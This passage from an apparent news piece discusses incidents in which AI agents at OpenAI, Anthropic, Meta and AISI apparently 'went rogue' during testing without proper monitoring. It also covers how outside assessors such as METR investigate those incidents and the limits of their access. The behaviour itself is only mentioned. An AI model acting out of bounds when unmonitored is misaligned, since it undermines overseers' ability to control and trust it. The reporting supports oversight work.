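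Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had different causes but all involved testing without proper monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Purpose-built monitoring would probably have shortened AISI's incident. It is a less complete solution for OpenAI, because staff there had seen the message board by June and let the run continue.

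Outside assessors are less likely to share an organisation's old assumptions, but they can check only what they have access to. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model involved. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say every removal important to their conclusions is noted in it. They acknowledge considering how their drafting and redaction decisions might affect companies' willingness to invite investigators in future, but they stand by their findings.

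METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader, covering transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowing staff to share confidential information. METR also wants investigators to be able to test the models involved by running them in similar situations, search the training data for related behaviour, and see what happens when developers remove parts of that data. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If a developer released a new model in that time, the assessors would need to repeat at least some of their tests on it before anyone relied on the results.
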